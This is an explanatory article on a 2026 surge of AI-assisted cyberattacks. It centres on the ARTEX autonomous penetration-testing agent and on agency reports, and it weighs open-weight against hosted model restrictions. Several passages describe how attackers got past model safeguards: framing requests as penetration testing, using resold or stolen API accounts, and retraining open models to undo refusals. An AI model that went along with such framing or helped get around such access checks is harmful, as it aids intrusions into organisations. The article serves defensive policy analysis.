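Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help investigate its July breach, and criminals could download the same model just as easily. In autumn 2026, agencies in Britain, Japan and the United States reported a surge of attacks and linked it to AI, with varying confidence. The FBI cited an analysis of attackers' tools in which cheap Chinese models were the most common. The attackers mostly got in through long-known weaknesses. Restrictions on the strongest hosted models do little against such attacks, though they may prevent harder ones.

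### A testing tool that attackers adopted

Many of the attackers used ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing that a Chinese developer published in July. The user names a target and a goal. One AI agent plans the next step, others carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, and all of them add what they find to a shared record, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). ARTEX does not include a model, so the user has to connect one, either a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open-weight one such as DeepSeek.

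Attackers were using ARTEX by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November. The developer had intended it for authorised tests and withdrew the code on 8 October, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

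Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state for an ARTEX attack through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI's alert says the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts, while The Hacker News describes attempts to log in to them. The Hacker News's account is more plausible, because Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting had failed (Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). When the attackers succeeded, they sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. Another Chinese group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, a success rate below 5%, which is good enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of organisations with little effort.

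### The British and American warnings

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), covers attacks with ARTEX and similar programs that organisations in several sectors had reported, but gives no number. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The programs search faster and more thoroughly than people do, and they cost little to run. They also generate so much traffic that defenders can easily detect them, though this may change if someone writes a quieter program.

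Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to record numbers of newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). AI-assisted attacks could still have increased, because an attacker who gets in with a leaked password does not need a new software flaw. Victims may also have taken some weeks to report the earliest attacks.

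The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), covers campaigns against government, police and other critical organisations since at least October. An executive order directs agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI does not give a number of incidents. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said that it had responded to "numerous incidents" by November, but it did not separate attempts from break-ins.

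The FBI identifies the use of AI partly from an attacker's behaviour, such as making decisions very fast, quickly changing requests that fail, and using passwords found moments before. These signs suggest AI but do not prove it, because a conventional program can also work fast. The evidence is stronger when the traffic contains a label such as "artex-auth-pentest", which some attackers left in place. AI's role in some attacks is therefore well established, but neither country has published enough to show how large the increase was.

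### Japan's breach reports

Japan did publish a count. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, whose *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* (2026) gives preliminary monthly totals:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
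| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The total of 2,094 compares with 1,256 for the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The number of people affected by the leaks, about 260 million, is roughly twice Japan's population because the commission counted people again each time a leak included their data.

The number of break-ins probably grew less than the number of reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. An attack on a cloud service can affect all its customers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each one filed a report, that attack alone would add more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

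A private survey cited by Jiji Press found that breaches at business cloud services rose from fewer than ten a month until the summer to 52 in November. The commission's figures omit many breaches at financial and telecoms companies, which report to other agencies (Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026)).

The commission does not mention AI. Japan's national cybersecurity office said in late October that the attackers may have used it (ScanNetSecurity, 2026), and on 5 November that they were highly likely to have done so (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Investigators also found traces of ARTEX in October attacks on Japanese companies. AI probably contributed to the surge, but nobody has shown how many of the 830 reports involved it.

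### Which attacks access rules can reach

The NCSC says attackers combine the hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller sells access to a hosted model without the developer's permission, for example through stolen accounts. The distinction determines whether anybody can cut the attacker off:

| How the attacker gets the model | Who receives the requests | What access rules can do |
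|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open-weight model | Only the attacker | Nothing once the weights are public |
| Rents an open-weight model from a hosting company | The hosting company | Close the account, though the attacker can change hosts or download the model |
| Buys access to a closed model from a reseller | The model's developer, through the reseller's account | Find and close the account, and make new ones harder to open |

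No agency has said how many attacks used each method. The FBI's November alert cites an analysis of attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, in which DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular. According to the alert, they were popular because they were capable and cheap, and lacked visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells hosted access, and the FBI does not say which the attackers used. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which suggests that at least one group was paying for a hosted service.

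DeepSeek could therefore have refused some of these attackers, whom the identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic could not have stopped. But a refusal would only have inconvenienced an attacker who could run the model elsewhere. Checks by American developers matter for the resold accounts, but nobody has published what share of the attacks used them. Investigators who obtain an attacker's copy of ARTEX can probably see which service it connects to, so agencies could publish each service's share without naming victims.

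### Twice as many flaws

Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

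A steady percentage sounds reassuring, but it implies that the number of exploited flaws doubled too:

- 2026: 100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400;
- 2025: fewer than 50,000 × 0.014, or fewer than 700.

The result is approximate. If the share had fallen from 1.44% to 1.36%, which both round to 1.4%, and the total had exactly doubled, the number of exploited flaws would have risen by a factor of about 1.9.

Better detection could account for part of the rise, because a flaw enters the exploited column only if somebody notices an attack that uses it. Suppose observers noticed half of all exploited flaws in 2025 and 70% in 2026. An apparent doubling would then correspond to a true increase of only 43%:

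2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

There are several reasons to expect detection to improve. Defenders can use AI to read logs that nobody had time to read, and noisy attack agents are easier to spot. A longer catalogue of known flaws also helps investigators recognise what an intruder used. There is also an error in the other direction, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit the flaws that became known in the autumn.

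These figures are also of little use for understanding the autumn attacks. One exploited flaw may have had a single victim or thousands. VulnCheck's total would not include many of the weaknesses on the FBI's list, such as weak administrator passwords and leaked credentials, because they are not software flaws. A company could install every patch on time and still lose its data through a password left in its website's code.

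### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

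Moonshot chose this method because the usual safeguards work badly on open-weight models. Anyone running such a model can leave out the developer's filters and, with a little more training, undo much of the model's training to refuse requests. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder, because an attacker has to find suitable material and pay for the computing.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter in a long attack. If an attack needed ten steps in a row and each succeeded at the test's rate, the chance of completing it would fall from 37% to 12%:

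0.905¹⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12.

An agent can usually retry a failed step, so the real effect would be smaller. The restricted model also kept 48 of the 57.5 points of improvement over its predecessor. A model that writes and analyses code well can work out much of how to hack without having read about it, which is also how Anthropic explains the abilities of Mythos Preview. Developers can therefore reduce an open model's hacking ability by selecting its training data, but they probably can't remove it without making the model a worse programmer.

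Defenders lose the same abilities. A hospital's response team that runs Kimi on its own computers, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2, may find that the model is slower to recognise an unusual attack. A user refused by a hosted model can apply for trusted access, but approval cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. Defenders may even lose more than attackers, because one skilled criminal could retrain the model and share the result with others, while a hospital would be unwise to install a copy from a stranger. Moonshot could reduce this loss by training a second version with the attack material, keeping it on its own servers and offering it to defenders it has checked.

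Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model. Outside testers could use such a gap to attack the hosted version while the developer can still change or withdraw it. A late withdrawal achieves little, as ARTEX showed.

### Whether open models make restrictions pointless

One argument against restricting hosted models is that if attackers can download a capable model, the restrictions hinder only people who obey the rules. The autumn attacks support this for the simplest kind of hacking, searching for exposed passwords. Cheap models were good enough for that, so refusing those attackers access to Mythos 5 would have made no difference.

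The argument is weaker for attacks that need skills open models do not yet have. In this year's ExploitGym results, the open-weight GLM-5.1 was far behind Mythos Preview. Newer open models are much better, with Kimi rising from 33% to 81% in one generation, but the strongest models are improving too. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). The trade in resold accounts suggests that some attackers still find hosted models worth the trouble, although they may be buying whatever access is cheapest.

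Restrictions therefore give defenders more time, usually some months, and how much they help depends on what defenders get done in that time. So far, Project Glasswing has led to quick repairs at some companies, but most of the flaws it reported to open-source maintainers remain unpatched.

A restriction should also end once anyone can download a model that performs the task about as well as the hosted one, because refusing then protects few people and still slows defenders down. Testers could run each major open-weight model through the exercises they already use for closed ones, and developers could relax their filters for tasks on which open-weight models have caught up. Explaining a known exploit would probably qualify already, while chaining together new flaws in a browser might not. Some caution would still make sense because hosted models are easier to use for people who lack hardware,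 but with ARTEX, switching models takes little more than changing a setting.

Giving defenders more access will not be enough by itself. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, but a hospital's agent could interrupt patient care by doing the same. The FBI's December notice recommends automating a few urgent steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and letting staff review them afterwards.

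The notice also criticises the traditional penetration test for happening only periodically and measuring resilience against attackers working at human speed. It recommends automated testing to find routes into important systems before an attacker's agent does. A yearly test can leave a new mistake unnoticed for up to 12 months, while an attack agent may find it within minutes. But automated testing requires a model that will attack the company's own network. If a hosted model refuses, the company may end up using the same open-weight models as the attackers.
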